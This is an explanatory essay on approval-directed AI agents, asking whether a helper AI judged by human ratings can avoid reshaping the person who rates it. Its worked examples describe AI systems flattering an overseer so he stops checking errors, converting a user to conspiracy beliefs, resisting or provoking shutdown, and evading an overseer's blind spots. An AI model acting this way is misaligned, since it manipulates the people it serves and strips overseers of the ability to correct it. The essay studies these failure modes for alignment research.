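# Human approval now or later as an AI's target, and whether a helper AI can avoid influencing the person it helps

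## The helper, its overseer and the question

An approval-directed agent is a proposed AI system that predicts how highly a human overseer would rate each action open to it, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend), proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to systems that pursue goals about how the world should turn out. Among other benefits, he expected that such a system would have no reason to manipulate its overseer. How far that holds depends on when the overseer gives the approval and how the AI may have influenced the overseer by then. The same issue arises for any helper, meaning an AI system that acts on behalf of a person. The overseer is the person whose judgement of the helper's actions counts, usually the person it helps.

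### How a score can reward changing the person who gives it

In his essay *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defines an optimiser as a box that takes a description of some function f and finds an x for which f(x) is high. For a route planner, x is a route, and f(x) is higher the shorter the drive. The definition doesn't restrict how f(x) comes to be high. If f(x) depends on the driving time shown on a clock, stopping the clock works as well as driving faster, provided the search can reach that option.

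Now suppose the score is a person's rating. A system can get a high rating by doing what the person likes, or by changing the person so that they like what it does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple numerical example. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy material or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being shown the material at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system shows him the material every time, the ratings he gives at the time of each step add up to 0 after two steps and +100 after three. A system that maximises this sum will therefore show him the material at every step of any run longer than two steps.

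Every rating in that sum is sincere. So is Alice's satisfaction in a milder case that Carroll and colleagues describe, in which she asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. It therefore helps her eat badly, and she ends up content. Nobody programmed either system to manipulate, but each has an incentive to influence, meaning that it can raise its score by changing the person.

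### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano explained his alternative with a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh does not need to rate anything at the time. In the easiest version Christiano considers, a question-answering system predicts how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

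Consequences still matter to Arthur, but only through Hugh's ratings, which should be higher for actions Hugh expects to turn out better. How far apart the ratings are also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh can prevent this by rating needless caution only slightly below the best action, and crossing a bridge that will collapse far below it.

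An example from the early discussion of the proposal shows how Arthur differs from the system that converted Bob. Suppose action X would cause Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh rates action Y 0.1 above X both before and after that change. A system that maximises the rating it ends up receiving takes X, because it gains 0.2 and gives up only 0.1. Arthur takes Y, because it compares both actions by the same standards, and Y rates 0.1 higher whether those are Hugh's standards before the change or after it.

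Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, describes the same move, building on Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). If an agent maximises the output of a human's evaluation, it will manipulate the human to raise that output. If the current human evaluates the agent's plans instead, the plan "brainwash the human" scores badly, because the person judging it has not been brainwashed yet. Byrnes compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest and greatly admires a friend who prizes honesty. That person will usually not trick the friend into thinking them honest. The trick would win the friend's admiration later, but the friend would be appalled by the plan, and the admirer feels that disapproval while considering it.

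Christiano had other reasons for preferring Arthur to an agent with goals about outcomes. To judge outcomes directly, an overseer must be able to evaluate whole futures, perhaps including worlds as foreign to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Judging an action requires much less. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To steer the AI well, the overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what the AI knows, and doesn't need to find out where it really is.

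Mistakes should also do less harm. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur acts half-heartedly and someone notices. By contrast, an agent with slightly wrong goals has a reason to hide the error, because it would lose those goals if it were corrected. The designers also decide very little in advance, because in a situation nobody foresaw, Arthur does whatever Hugh would most approve of, which can include repairing its own design.

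Christiano conceded that this design limits Arthur's competence. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the lesser of their two abilities sets the quality of its decisions. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think good, which may not be good. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthening both together, with AI assistance for the overseer. Byrnes doubts that the training scheme Christiano built around this idea, iterated distillation and amplification (the IDA of the title), would work well. He gives the example of an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers a plan in terms its supervisor has never heard of, so the supervisor's approval cannot guide it.

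Demski and Byrnes also argue that no human can supply all the evaluations a capable AI would need. A person going about the day considers several plans a second, and such an AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned model of the overseer has to supply the rest, and its judgments may differ from the person's. Byrnes still thinks the approval-directed idea may have some merit, but as of March 2026 has no plan for building such an agent safely.

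Christiano also admits that his proposal leaves room for manipulation. In practice he would train the agent on real human judgements, so a human would have to look at some of the proposed actions. Training would then favour proposals that distort the judgement of whoever views them. This would bring back, during review, the incentive to influence that Arthur was supposed to lack. Christiano notes that some safety researchers regard this as a deal-breaker. He treats it as one of the problems that need work, which seems fair for weak systems but much less so for a system that knows its reviewer well.

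### Act-based agents

Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with systems that do what the user would tell them to do and systems that do what the user would prefer them to do. He called all three kinds "act-based" in *Act based agents*. They all serve the user's short-term preferences about what the AI should do now, and leave the user's long-term aims to the user.

Christiano acknowledged that there is no sharp line between short-term and long-term preferences. A chess player has preferences about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning the game, the respect that winning brings and living a fulfilling life. He could not say exactly where in that series the preferences stop being narrow, or why it matters. He was clearer about the drawback of act-based agents, which is that they have only as much foresight as their users. The users therefore cannot fall too far behind the systems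 they use. He thought it acceptable for a human to need a few days, with help from other AI systems, to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds.

One short-term preference does special work in his argument: most people want to be able to correct the AI that is helping them.

### Two senses of corrigibility

That property is called corrigibility, and the word has a narrower and a broader meaning. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from a problem with agents that maximise a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Such an agent will usually score better by its present function if it keeps that function, so by default it gains from stopping its programmers when they try to change it or switch it off. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates such attempts, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs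 or reports broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems. People often shorten this to not resisting shutdown or modification.

The shortened version omits the condition about manipulation, which Soares and colleagues took seriously. They modelled an agent with a shutdown button that its programmers may or may not press. If being shut down gives the agent too little utility, it gains by making a press less likely, for example by deceiving the programmers. If being shut down gives it too much, it gains by provoking a press, perhaps by doing harm. Balancing the utilities removes both incentives in the simplest case, but the researchers could not show that any design they examined met all their requirements. They wanted a system with no incentive to manipulate its programmers, rather than one penalised for doing so, because a penalised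 agent would search for ways of affecting the programmers' beliefs that the penalty's definition does not cover.

Christiano's 2017 essay, also titled *Corrigibility*, uses the word in what he calls "the broadest possible sense". A corrigible AI in this sense helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix their mistakes. It also helps them stay informed about what it is doing, make better decisions, clarify their preferences, and remain in effective control of their resources and AI systems. The question of whether a helper can avoid influencing its overseer concerns this broad sense, because a helper could switch off promptly whenever asked and still have influenced what its overseer asks for.

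Christiano expected act-based agents to have the broad kind of corrigibility with almost no extra work. An agent that optimises for its overseer's short-term preferences would have misjudged them if the overseer were unhappy with how corrigible it is, because wanting a corrigible AI is one of those preferences. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent would turn off because the overseer prefers that, without needing carefully balanced payoffs.

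The agent must then predict what people would object to, which Christiano thought was easy. An agent does not need a detailed model of people to foresee that they object to being lied to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, suggested that this only looks easy to humans. Christiano replied that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is objectively simpler than devising a misleading plan, so an agent that can devise one should also be able to recognize one. This is plausible for outright deception, but less so where people themselves disagree about whether they are being misled. It also assumes that the plan's description includes the misleading part. Finally, Christiano claimed only that the agent will be corrigible if its overseer wants it to be, so his argument does not cover an overseer who does not mind being steered.

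### The basin of attraction

Christiano argued that an agent with a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's values would normally pass the distortion on to any successor it built, but a corrigible agent would not. Even with a rough understanding of the overseer's preferences, it would know that the overseer wants that understanding to improve. Corrigible agents should therefore build, or help people build, more corrigible ones. He called this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a designer only has to start somewhere inside it and later corrections will make the agents more corrigible. Others had imagined that AI development left much less room for error. He granted that his picture was simplified, since some small changes to a mind could still take it out of the basin, and designers would have to keep likely successors inside.

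Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that the corrections will stop. Gillen compares the task to testing a cargo ship on a lake and then promising that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests expose leaks that the builders can fix, but they can't expose the flaws that would sink the ship at sea. Finding those takes a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and Gillen thinks AI developers lack the equivalent theory. In an example that applies to agents like Arthur, an agent that models its overseer well enough to know the overseer's blind spots can avoid everything the overseer would notice and still pursue things the overseer would reject on reflection. Gillen reports some success in persuading Max Harms, whose own proposal relied on the basin. The objection undercuts the inference that an AI that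 has passed every available test is safely inside a basin, though it does not show that no basin exists.

The basin argument also treats the overseer's preferences as a fixed low point toward which the system moves. If the helper's own conduct changes those preferences, the low point moves, and the system could settle there while the person ends up in a position they would never have chosen. This problem raises the two questions that follow, both of which were at issue when Alex Zhu challenged Christiano on the point in 2018.

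One question is whether approval of each action determines what happens to the human. Hugh might approve of everything Arthur does, one action at a time, without those approvals determining what sort of person Hugh becomes.

The other question is whether anyone can build a helper that puts no optimisation pressure on the human, meaning that it never chooses an action because of its effect on the person. Broad corrigibility makes this harder, because a broadly corrigible helper is meant to keep people informed, improve their decisions and clarify their preferences, all of which are effects on a person.

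## Who judges, and when: approval now and approval later defined

Both questions depend on whose rating the helper is trying to raise. Let $H_0$ be the overseer just before the helper acts, and let $H_1(a)$ be the same person after action $a$ has had its effects. $R(h, a)$ is the rating, from 0 to 1, that person $h$ gives action $a$. The helper must estimate these ratings, so it uses their expected values, written with $\mathbb{E}$.

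An agent that maximises present approval takes the action with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[R(H_0, a)]$$

An agent that maximises later approval takes the action with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[R(H_1(a), a)]$$

The formula for present approval contains $a$ once, as the action Hugh rates. The formula for later approval contains it twice, because the action also helps determine what Hugh is like when he rates it. An action can therefore score well on later approval by turning Hugh into someone who likes it. This doesn't raise its score on present approval, which uses the rating of Hugh as he was before the action.

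There are two important variants. Informed present approval is the rating Hugh would give if he kept his present values but knew how the action would really turn out, which can be written $R(H_0^{o(a)}, a)$, with $o(a)$ standing for the true outcome. Idealised approval, $R(H^*, a)$, is the rating he would give after reflecting at great length. The judge's values and the judge's information can vary separately across these options:

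| Option | The judge's values | The judge's information |
|---|---|---|
| Present approval | Hugh's before the action | What he can work out from the proposal |
| Later approval | Hugh's after the action | What he has noticed or come to believe since |
| Informed present approval | Hugh's before the action | The true outcome |
| Idealised approval | Those he would hold after long reflection | Whatever the reflection turns up |

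Present approval gradually becomes informed present approval as Hugh learns more about a proposal. *Approval directed agents*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, describes a version of Christiano's proposal in which the hypothetical Hugh is very well informed and can use powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time and hindsight.

### Two worked examples

Suppose Arthur has made an error in some accounts that Hugh relies on. Arthur can admit it, or he can flatter Hugh until Hugh stops checking the accounts. Hugh rates the admission 0.7 now and would still rate it 0.7 afterwards. He rates the flattery 0.3 now, because he can see what it would do to him, but would rate it 0.95 once it had worked. An agent that maximises present approval would therefore admit the error, while one that maximises later approval would flatter Hugh.

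Suppose Hugh shows Arthur a draft funding application with serious faults. Hugh would rate blunt criticism 0.4 now, because he thinks the draft is nearly finished and the criticism would sting, but 0.9 after fixing the faults and winning the funding. He would rate praise 0.8 now, but 0.2 after the funder turned the application down. His ratings change only because he has better information. His values stay the same, since he wants the money and dislikes harsh comments as much as before. Arthur would therefore praise the draft if the target is Hugh's present approval, and criticise it if the target is his later approval.

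| Action | Present approval | Later approval | Informed present approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the error | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flatter Hugh until he stops checking | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Criticise the draft bluntly | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Praise the draft | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Informed present approval gives the better answer in both cases. It matches the present ratings for the accounts, because Hugh already understood what the flattery would do. It matches the later ratings for the application, where only his knowledge had changed. The time of the rating determines both the judge's values and what the judge knows, and the best time for one can be a bad time for the other.

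The accounts example depends on Hugh knowing what the flattery will do. Suppose the proposal he considers says only that the agent will thank him for his careful oversight and tell him that the accounts look healthy. He might rate that 0.8, above the 0.7 he gives the admission, and an agent that maximises present approval would then flatter him. When he gives that rating, he is still applying his own standards, but to a description that leaves out the part he would object to. Present approval therefore protects Hugh from a plan to change him only if he can tell that the plan would change him.

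In principle, Arthur can close this gap without telling Hugh anything, because the rating is hypothetical. If Arthur knows that the flattery will end the checking, it can estimate the rating Hugh would give if he knew that too, which is 0.3. But in training, Arthur learns to predict ratings from those given by real people, who knew only what they had seen. An agent that fits such data well may therefore predict the uninformed 0.8. Researchers have tested one remedy, which is to let raters see the consequences before they rate.

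### How the later judge differs

A common argument for judging afterwards is that people refine their wants and evaluations over time. This holds for the funding application, but in the accounts example Hugh may know less later than he did at the start. He may have given the 0.95 rating because he stopped checking and wrongly believes that the accounts are sound, in which case learning the truth would lower it. Or he may have come to enjoy the flattery and no longer care about errors, in which case learning the truth would not change it.

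The formal work on changing preferences does not separate these cases. Carroll and colleagues use a single variable, $\theta$, for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. This is enough to show that an incentive to influence the person exists, but not whether better information would remove it.

Under final reward, one of the objectives they analyse, the person as they are at the end rates everything that happened. For a single action, this is the same as later approval. In Bob's case, final reward is more dangerous than the running total of ratings. The running total made converting him worthwhile only over three or more steps, but if the converted Bob does all the rating, converting him is worthwhile after a single step.

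Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings. Raters compare replies after reading them, so they can end up preferring a reply because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides information. A rater who has just read a persuasive reply is already $H_1(a)$, though usually a version very close to $H_0$.

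Approval now and approval later can differ because using an AI can change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with an AI over 28 days, and researchers asked them at the start and the end whom they would prefer to discuss personal issues with. In the group that kept to non-personal topics, the share preferring a human barely changed, from 83.1% to 81.6%. After adjusting for initial preferences, the odds of preferring the AI at the end were about three times as high in the group that discussed personal matters as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the group that could talk about anything. Most people did not switch, but the kind of conversation affected what they later wanted.

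*PRISM-X* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its researchers showed 530 people the descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still represented their preferences. Rereading their own words probably made people more likely to agree. The two results are also compatible, since someone can still want an honest and polite AI while becoming more willing to confide in one.

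*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. This complicates $H_0$ as much as $H_1(a)$. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. Their preferences also differ depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. So $R(H_0, a)$ may have no definite value until someone decides how to ask the question, and whoever decides has some influence over the answer. The paper also describes preferences as layered, from immediate wants through goals and identity to abstract values. Alice can crave junk food and plan to eat healthily at the same moment, and the phrase "Alice's present values" doesn't specify which should determine her rating.

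### Short-term preferences-on-reflection

Christiano's eventual target was closer to idealised approval than the word "approval" suggests. In exchanges with Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, he explained that corrigibility is about "short-term preferences-on-reflection". "Short-term" describes what the preferences are about, such as what the AI does next, or whether the user stays informed and in control in the near future. "On reflection" describes how much thought has gone into them, which can be years even for a preference about what an assistant does in the next minute.

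A reader illustrated the phrase with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Its long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests before any search, and its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it chooses after an extensive search. Christiano added that with a good enough search, this amounts to ranking each move by the true chance of winning after it. The preference is still about the next move, but it depends on how that move affects the rest of the game.

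Christiano needed the reflection because people can be wrong about their own situation. Hugh may be unable to tell whether he is in control of his affairs. If Arthur aimed only to make Hugh feel in control, flattery might be enough. Arthur therefore has to aim for what Hugh would count as control if he understood what was going on.

Dai pointed out that if the AI concludes, rightly or wrongly, that Hugh would on reflection want it to keep running, it would act against his actual attempt to switch it off, and so fail the narrower test of corrigibility from 2015. Christiano answered that being corrigible and satisfying these preferences are different things. He said that whether an act-based agent is corrigible depends on what its user would want on reflection, and that designers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway for robustness. He also granted that a particular process of reflection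 could go wrong, for example by producing a selfish Hugh whose values oppose the present Hugh's.

Dai also worried that the AI would have to learn how Hugh would want to reflect and start from an accurate picture of him. This seems to be the main drawback of idealising the judge, because the real Hugh can object when a prediction about him is wrong but would struggle to dispute a claim about what he would think after a thousand years.

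### Two problems of wireheading

The case for using $H_0$ as the judge has a close parallel in the theory of agents that can change their own goals. An agent wireheads when it obtains its reward signal directly and neglects whatever the signal was meant to measure. Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard version of this problem, and *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes how different designs respond to them.

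In the easy version, a module inside the agent computes utility. If the agent plans to maximise the module's future output, it gains by editing the module to output a higher number. The remedy is to score each imagined future with the current module. A future in which the agent has edited the module and stopped doing anything useful then scores badly.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In one example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command in place of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent evaluates the future with its current utility function and anticipates the effects of the modification. A chess program that used its current function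 but assumed it would go on playing as before would evaluate the command as harmless.

In the accounts example, Hugh's present values correspond to the current utility function, and his knowledge that the flattery will end his checking corresponds to anticipation. His uncorrupted values don't help him if he lacks that knowledge.

The hard version of the problem arises when the agent is meant to maximise a person's judgement, because it can raise that judgement by deceiving or brainwashing the person. The corresponding remedy is to let the current human judge the agent's plans. Demski describes approval-direction as an attempt to turn the hard problem into the easy one by treating the human as the evaluation module. The parallel is weaker in one respect, because an agent can run its own utility function on any future it can represent, while Hugh is outside the machine, thinks slowly and sees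 only the information that reaches him.

### Hibbard's earlier proposal

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), published two years before Christiano's proposal, Hibbard considered a related one, in which an AI learns a detailed model of the world, including the people in it. The AI then asks the modelled people how much they value the futures in which they find themselves, and acts to raise their answers. Hibbard saw that such an AI would have a motive to modify people so that they became easier to satisfy. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested reinforcing an AI's behaviour with the happiness it recognised in faces and voices, which had the same flaw because it could lead the AI to alter people so that they looked happier.

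The solution was a small change to a formula. Let $d$ be a person, $z_0$ the present and $z'$ a possible future. Hibbard replaced

$$u_d(z')(h_d(z')) \quad \text{with} \quad u_d(z_0)(h_d(z'))$$

The first bracket after $u_d$ gives the time from which the person's values come, and $h_d(z')$ is the future life that the person evaluates. After the change, people judge their future lives by their present values, so the AI can't raise the score by changing their later values. To calculate the score, the AI runs two copies of its model, one set in the present and one in the future. The modelled person from the present explores the future through interactive sights and sounds, then rates it from 0 to 1. Hibbard also counted only people who exist at the present moment, since the AI could otherwise raise the average by creating new people who are easy to please.

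Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, develops this into a general scheme for judging outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. The scheme applies informed present approval to whole futures, so the judge has to do more than in Christiano's version, where Hugh only compares actions. Hibbard also lets the modelled person see only a short interval at the end of each possible future. Hugh might meet a later self who is calm and content without finding out how he became so. He would need to see the flattery itself to rate it at 0.3.

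### Pride as a working example

None of this shows that a capable mind could work with a judge built into its planning, but Byrnes argues in a March 2026 post that some human minds already do. The main evidence is the person who takes pride in being honest, whom Byrnes calls Alex. Alex imagines the admired friend, Hugh, and feels his disapproval. Byrnes attributes this feeling to "Approval Reward", a hypothesised part of the brain's innate reward system.

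This differs from wanting a good reputation. Byrnes points to people who act on their self-image when they are sure nobody will find out, and even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. An agent that maximised later approval would do the opposite there. Byrnes makes the modest, reasonable claim that the structure is compatible with powerful general intelligence. That doesn't show the structure is reliable, and Byrnes allows that Alex might trick Hugh anyway.

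The two obstacles that Byrnes takes from Demski remain. The judge inside the AI has to be a learned substitute for the person, and nobody has shown what would keep its judgments consistent with the person's when the AI considers something new.

What the human understands also limits the judge, and this limit is tighter under present approval than under later approval. When Hugh judges only the results, Arthur can use ideas that Hugh could never follow, as long as he likes the results. When the judging happens during planning, an imitation of Hugh has to approve each idea, and Hugh may not know what the words mean. This check blocks the plan to brainwash Hugh, but it can also block a good plan that he can't assess.

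Dai raised a different objection in reply to the post, which is that no feedback corrects the imagined Hugh if he drifts away from what is actually good. Alex responds to what he believes Hugh values, and Byrnes notes that the admired figure could be dead or a cartoon character. Dai also could not think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy, where results are hard to check, who was motivated mainly by the approval of a fictional or historical figure. People in those fields seemed to Dai to want approval from living colleagues.

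Byrnes replied that the post was a case study, not a plan. For that purpose, it was enough that a few people sometimes act this way, because that shows a brain can do it. This answers the point about motives but not the one about feedback. The obvious way to correct an imagined Hugh is to ask the real one how things went. But he answers after Arthur has acted, and Arthur may have changed him by then. Training on his answer would bring back some of the incentive that present approval was meant to remove.

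### How long the present judge stays in place

Defining $H_0$ as Hugh before the action doesn't settle which Hugh to use when there are many actions. The designers could record Hugh's values once, at the start, and use them permanently. Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward, and it can lock people into their old values. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy material. If he later loses interest, it will convert him again, whatever he now wants.

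Judging a system by a person's original values doesn't even guarantee that it will leave those values unchanged. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him to live as a poet. That life turns him against poetry, but the assistant keeps him at it because the original Derek would have approved.

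Hibbard thought permanent values were the greater danger, and compared them to running today's world on the prejudices of past centuries. Hibbard's agent therefore relearns people's values periodically, perhaps at every time step. Hibbard wrote this updating into the agent's definition because an agent free to choose might keep the values it had.

An approval-directed agent updates in the same way if $H_0$ means Hugh as he is before each new action. If Hugh changes his mind, Arthur will follow. But the Hugh who judges Tuesday's action is also the $H_1(a)$ that resulted from Monday's action.

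## Does approval of each step leave the destination open?

In April 2018, Alex Zhu argued in a post on the forum LessWrong that a corrigible superintelligence could lead humanity, one approved step at a time, to a place people would have refused to go at the start. Christiano replied in the comments, where he and Zhu disagreed about whether present approval leaves anything open, partly because they meant different things by it.

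### The messiah and the uploads

Zhu compares a corrigible AI to a messiah who sincerely tries to help his followers, takes their criticism seriously, is open about his plans and helps them work out what they want. He never has to coerce anyone, because they so strongly want to do what he suggests. Zhu thinks the followers would consider him corrigible in Christiano's broad sense. But the messiah might also think they should all drink cyanide, and they might happily comply.

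Zhu did not expect a corrigible AI to do anything that crude. In the post's main story, an AI tries to act only in ways its operators would approve. It saves the world from self-destruction, then cures disease, ends hunger, and lets people upload their minds to a virtual world. Some resist until they see how well the uploaded people live, and soon 90% of humanity has uploaded. The uploads ask for a better world and sharper minds. A few years later, they have all decided to spend eternity in tranquil bliss.

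Back on Earth, the last moral philosopher asks the AI to help animals that are suffering in the wild. The AI answers that this would take computing power it could be using for the uploads' bliss. It agrees that the uploads would have wanted to help the animals if they had thought about it first. But they never thought about it, and now they would strongly disapprove of any interruption. The AI has deceived nobody. People knew it meant them to develop only in ways they would keep endorsing, and it did not foresee the details of the outcome far in advance.

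An earlier post, *Reframing misaligned AGI's*, raises the same worry more briefly: a superintelligence that learned from human approval would have no malice toward people, but the result might be much the same as if it did.

### From yes-men to unconstrained variables

Zhu first said the danger was that the AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. Christiano objected that this describes an agent that maximises later approval, whereas his agent maximises present approval.

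The story does blur the two. The AI tells the philosopher that leaving the uploads alone gets it a lot of approval, which sounds like a running total of later ratings. But the animals would fare no better under an AI that kept no total and considered only how the uploads, as they are now, would rate an interruption, because the uploads would rate it very low.

Zhu withdrew the claim about yes-men but still expected the AI to push people in some undesirable direction. Zhu now argued that optimising for high approval now "leaves a huge number of variables unconstrained", and imagined an AI with the values of an Islamic State suicide bomber that gets high approval throughout and eventually persuades its operator to adopt those values. If present approval doesn't determine which values the operator ends up with, something else must. Zhu first guessed that this would be the operator's future approval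 or the AI's own model of what the operator would value on reflection, and found both possibilities frightening.

Christiano answered that "Optimizing for X is basically a complete description." He allowed that someone who trains a system to pursue X may get one that pursues Y, but he did not think future approval or idealised preferences were especially likely Ys. He expected something more alien. Zhu agreed and restated the point that many different systems could all try as hard as possible to get approval, and succeed, by methods that lead to very different and mostly undesirable outcomes.

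In a parallel thread, Christiano said that an AI optimising its behaviour to have some effect on the human is practically the central case that corrigibility should exclude. Zhu replied that this makes no sense if present approval leaves important variables open, because those variables are effects on the human. As an example, Zhu imagined being told to keep an infant alive in the wilderness but not to optimise for any other effect on the child, and expected to be "extremely confused about how to proceed".

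Christiano saw no ambiguity, apart from the usual difficulty of defining what would happen under each option. In his view, the guardian should choose the action that gives the child the best chance of survival. Dai pointed out that a rule like this could lead to manipulation, for example if an AI converted its user to a religion because a church would provide support. Christiano agreed, but said that nobody was proposing such a rule and that he still didn't understand what was unconstrained.

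Each of them seems right about part of the infant's case. A guardian who follows Christiano's rule will nearly always know what to do. But the guardian must speak some language to the child and either comfort it or let it cry, and these choices affect who the child becomes. If strictness improves the odds of survival even very slightly, the rule requires a strict upbringing. If two languages serve equally well, the guardian chooses between them by habit. So the rule can determine the child's character, though nobody wrote it for that purpose, while leaving the child's language open.

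Zhu accepted that Christiano's definition of corrigibility would work if present approval left no important variables unconstrained. Whether it works therefore depends largely on what "unconstrained" means.

### Four meanings of "unconstrained"

In the simplest case, several actions tie for the highest expected rating, and an instruction to take the highest-rated action does not pick one of them. Exact ties may be rare, but near ties should be common. If Arthur's estimates of Hugh's ratings can be wrong by 0.05, it can't reliably tell an action that Hugh would rate 0.90 from one he would rate 0.91, and its errors will often decide which one it takes. Those errors need not be random, since a learned model of Hugh may be wrong in the same direction every time.

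Zhu may instead have meant that no rating covers the whole path. Hugh's ratings could pick out exactly one action at every step even if he never rated where those actions lead. This reading fits Zhu's remark that people could reach a massive range of outcomes, most of them undesirable, by following suggestions they would enthusiastically endorse one at a time.

Zhu's restatement concerns different systems that score equally well. Suppose Hugh asks for help with a legal dispute. One helper explains the law so clearly that he can handle the next dispute himself. Another settles the dispute for him, and he comes to rely on that helper. Hugh rates both answers 0.9. Christiano's formula covers every possible action, but a real helper compares only the actions it thinks of. Neither helper thought of the other's answer, so neither had to choose between two equally rated options.

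Finally, training might produce a system that pursues something other than approval. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, and the suicide-bomber AI seems to be an example. That AI has its own aims and needs approval only to avoid being stopped. An approval-directed agent, as Christiano defined it, has no other aims to pursue when Hugh's ratings leave it a choice. The example is a fair warning about training, but it does not show a gap in the objective.

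Christiano's reply is strongest against the claim that an agent with a complete objective must also have a second one, but it does not show that Hugh has judged where the approved steps lead.

### A model of Hugh's outlook

Suppose a whole number represents Hugh's outlook, which starts at 0. At each step, Arthur can propose to move it by −1, 0 or +1. Hugh rates all three proposals 0.9, whatever his current outlook. But if asked at the start, he would have rated ending at 10 only 0.1.

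Over ten steps there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences. Hugh approves of every step in all of them, and they end at 21 different positions, from −10 to 10. If Arthur breaks ties at random, Hugh has about a 97% chance of ending within five positions of where he began, and only one sequence takes him to 10.

If Arthur habitually proposes +1 when the scores are tied, however, Hugh is certain to reach 10. The difference between this habit and random choice grows with time. After 1,000 steps, random choices would leave Hugh about 26 positions from the start (root mean square, a standard measure of typical distance), while the habit would take him 1,000 positions away. So even if most approved sequences end badly, the likelihood of a bad ending depends heavily on whether something keeps pushing the choices in the same direction.

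Now suppose Hugh rates +1 slightly higher, at 0.91. He might, for instance, enjoy political commentary a little more partisan than he is. Arthur now has exactly one best action at each step, so the objective is as complete as Christiano said. Arthur proposes +1 ten times, and Hugh ends at 10.

Nobody chose that destination. Hugh rated individual moves, and Arthur maximised those ratings. The ratings for the whole journey add up to 9.1, compared with 9.0 if Hugh had stayed where he was, but he has ended up in a position he would have rated 0.1 at the start.

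One commenter on Zhu's post suggested quantilising, which means choosing at random among the better options instead of always taking the best one. That could work well in this model. If Arthur treats all three moves as good enough and picks one at random, it loses less than 0.01 of rating per step on average, and Hugh usually stays near 0. But the model has equal numbers of moves in each direction. If most of the acceptable proposals Arthur can think of lean the same way, choosing among them at random will move Hugh that way too.

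### The argument as four claims

Zhu's argument comes to this:

1. Many sequences of fully approved steps exist.
2. They end in very different places.
3. The differences are largely effects on the human.
4. Whatever selects among the sequences is optimising the human.

The claim about what selects among the sequences depends on what it means to aim at an effect. In the model, Arthur took Hugh to 10 by following Hugh's ratings, without considering where Hugh would end up. We can test the other three claims without deciding whether that counts as optimising Hugh.

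If "approved" means that every step passes some mark, many sequences are approved. But Arthur has to take the best action, not just any that passes, so when Hugh rates +1 at 0.91, only one of the 59,049 acceptable sequences remains. This matters less for systems that people could build, because they will estimate Hugh's ratings imperfectly and overlook many possible actions. Different helpers could therefore lead him along different approved paths.

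Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, gives a case where this freedom is very wide. A billionaire wants to leave money to a good charity but has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, so he asks his valet to teach him. The valet could direct him towards effective altruism, a movement that looks for where money does the most good. The valet could also stress low administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or emphasise helping people like himself. All of these lessons fit the billionaire's undeveloped values. He may prefer one because it is clearer or more enjoyable, but that is not a judgement about the kind of person each lesson would make him.

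The billionaire example also shows how approved paths can end in different places. He may give to different charities for the rest of his life depending on whether he becomes an effective altruist or someone who wants to help his own community. But he might instead keep thinking after the lessons end and reach the same view whichever lesson he heard first. In the outlook model, the paths separate because nothing in Hugh's ratings brings him back.

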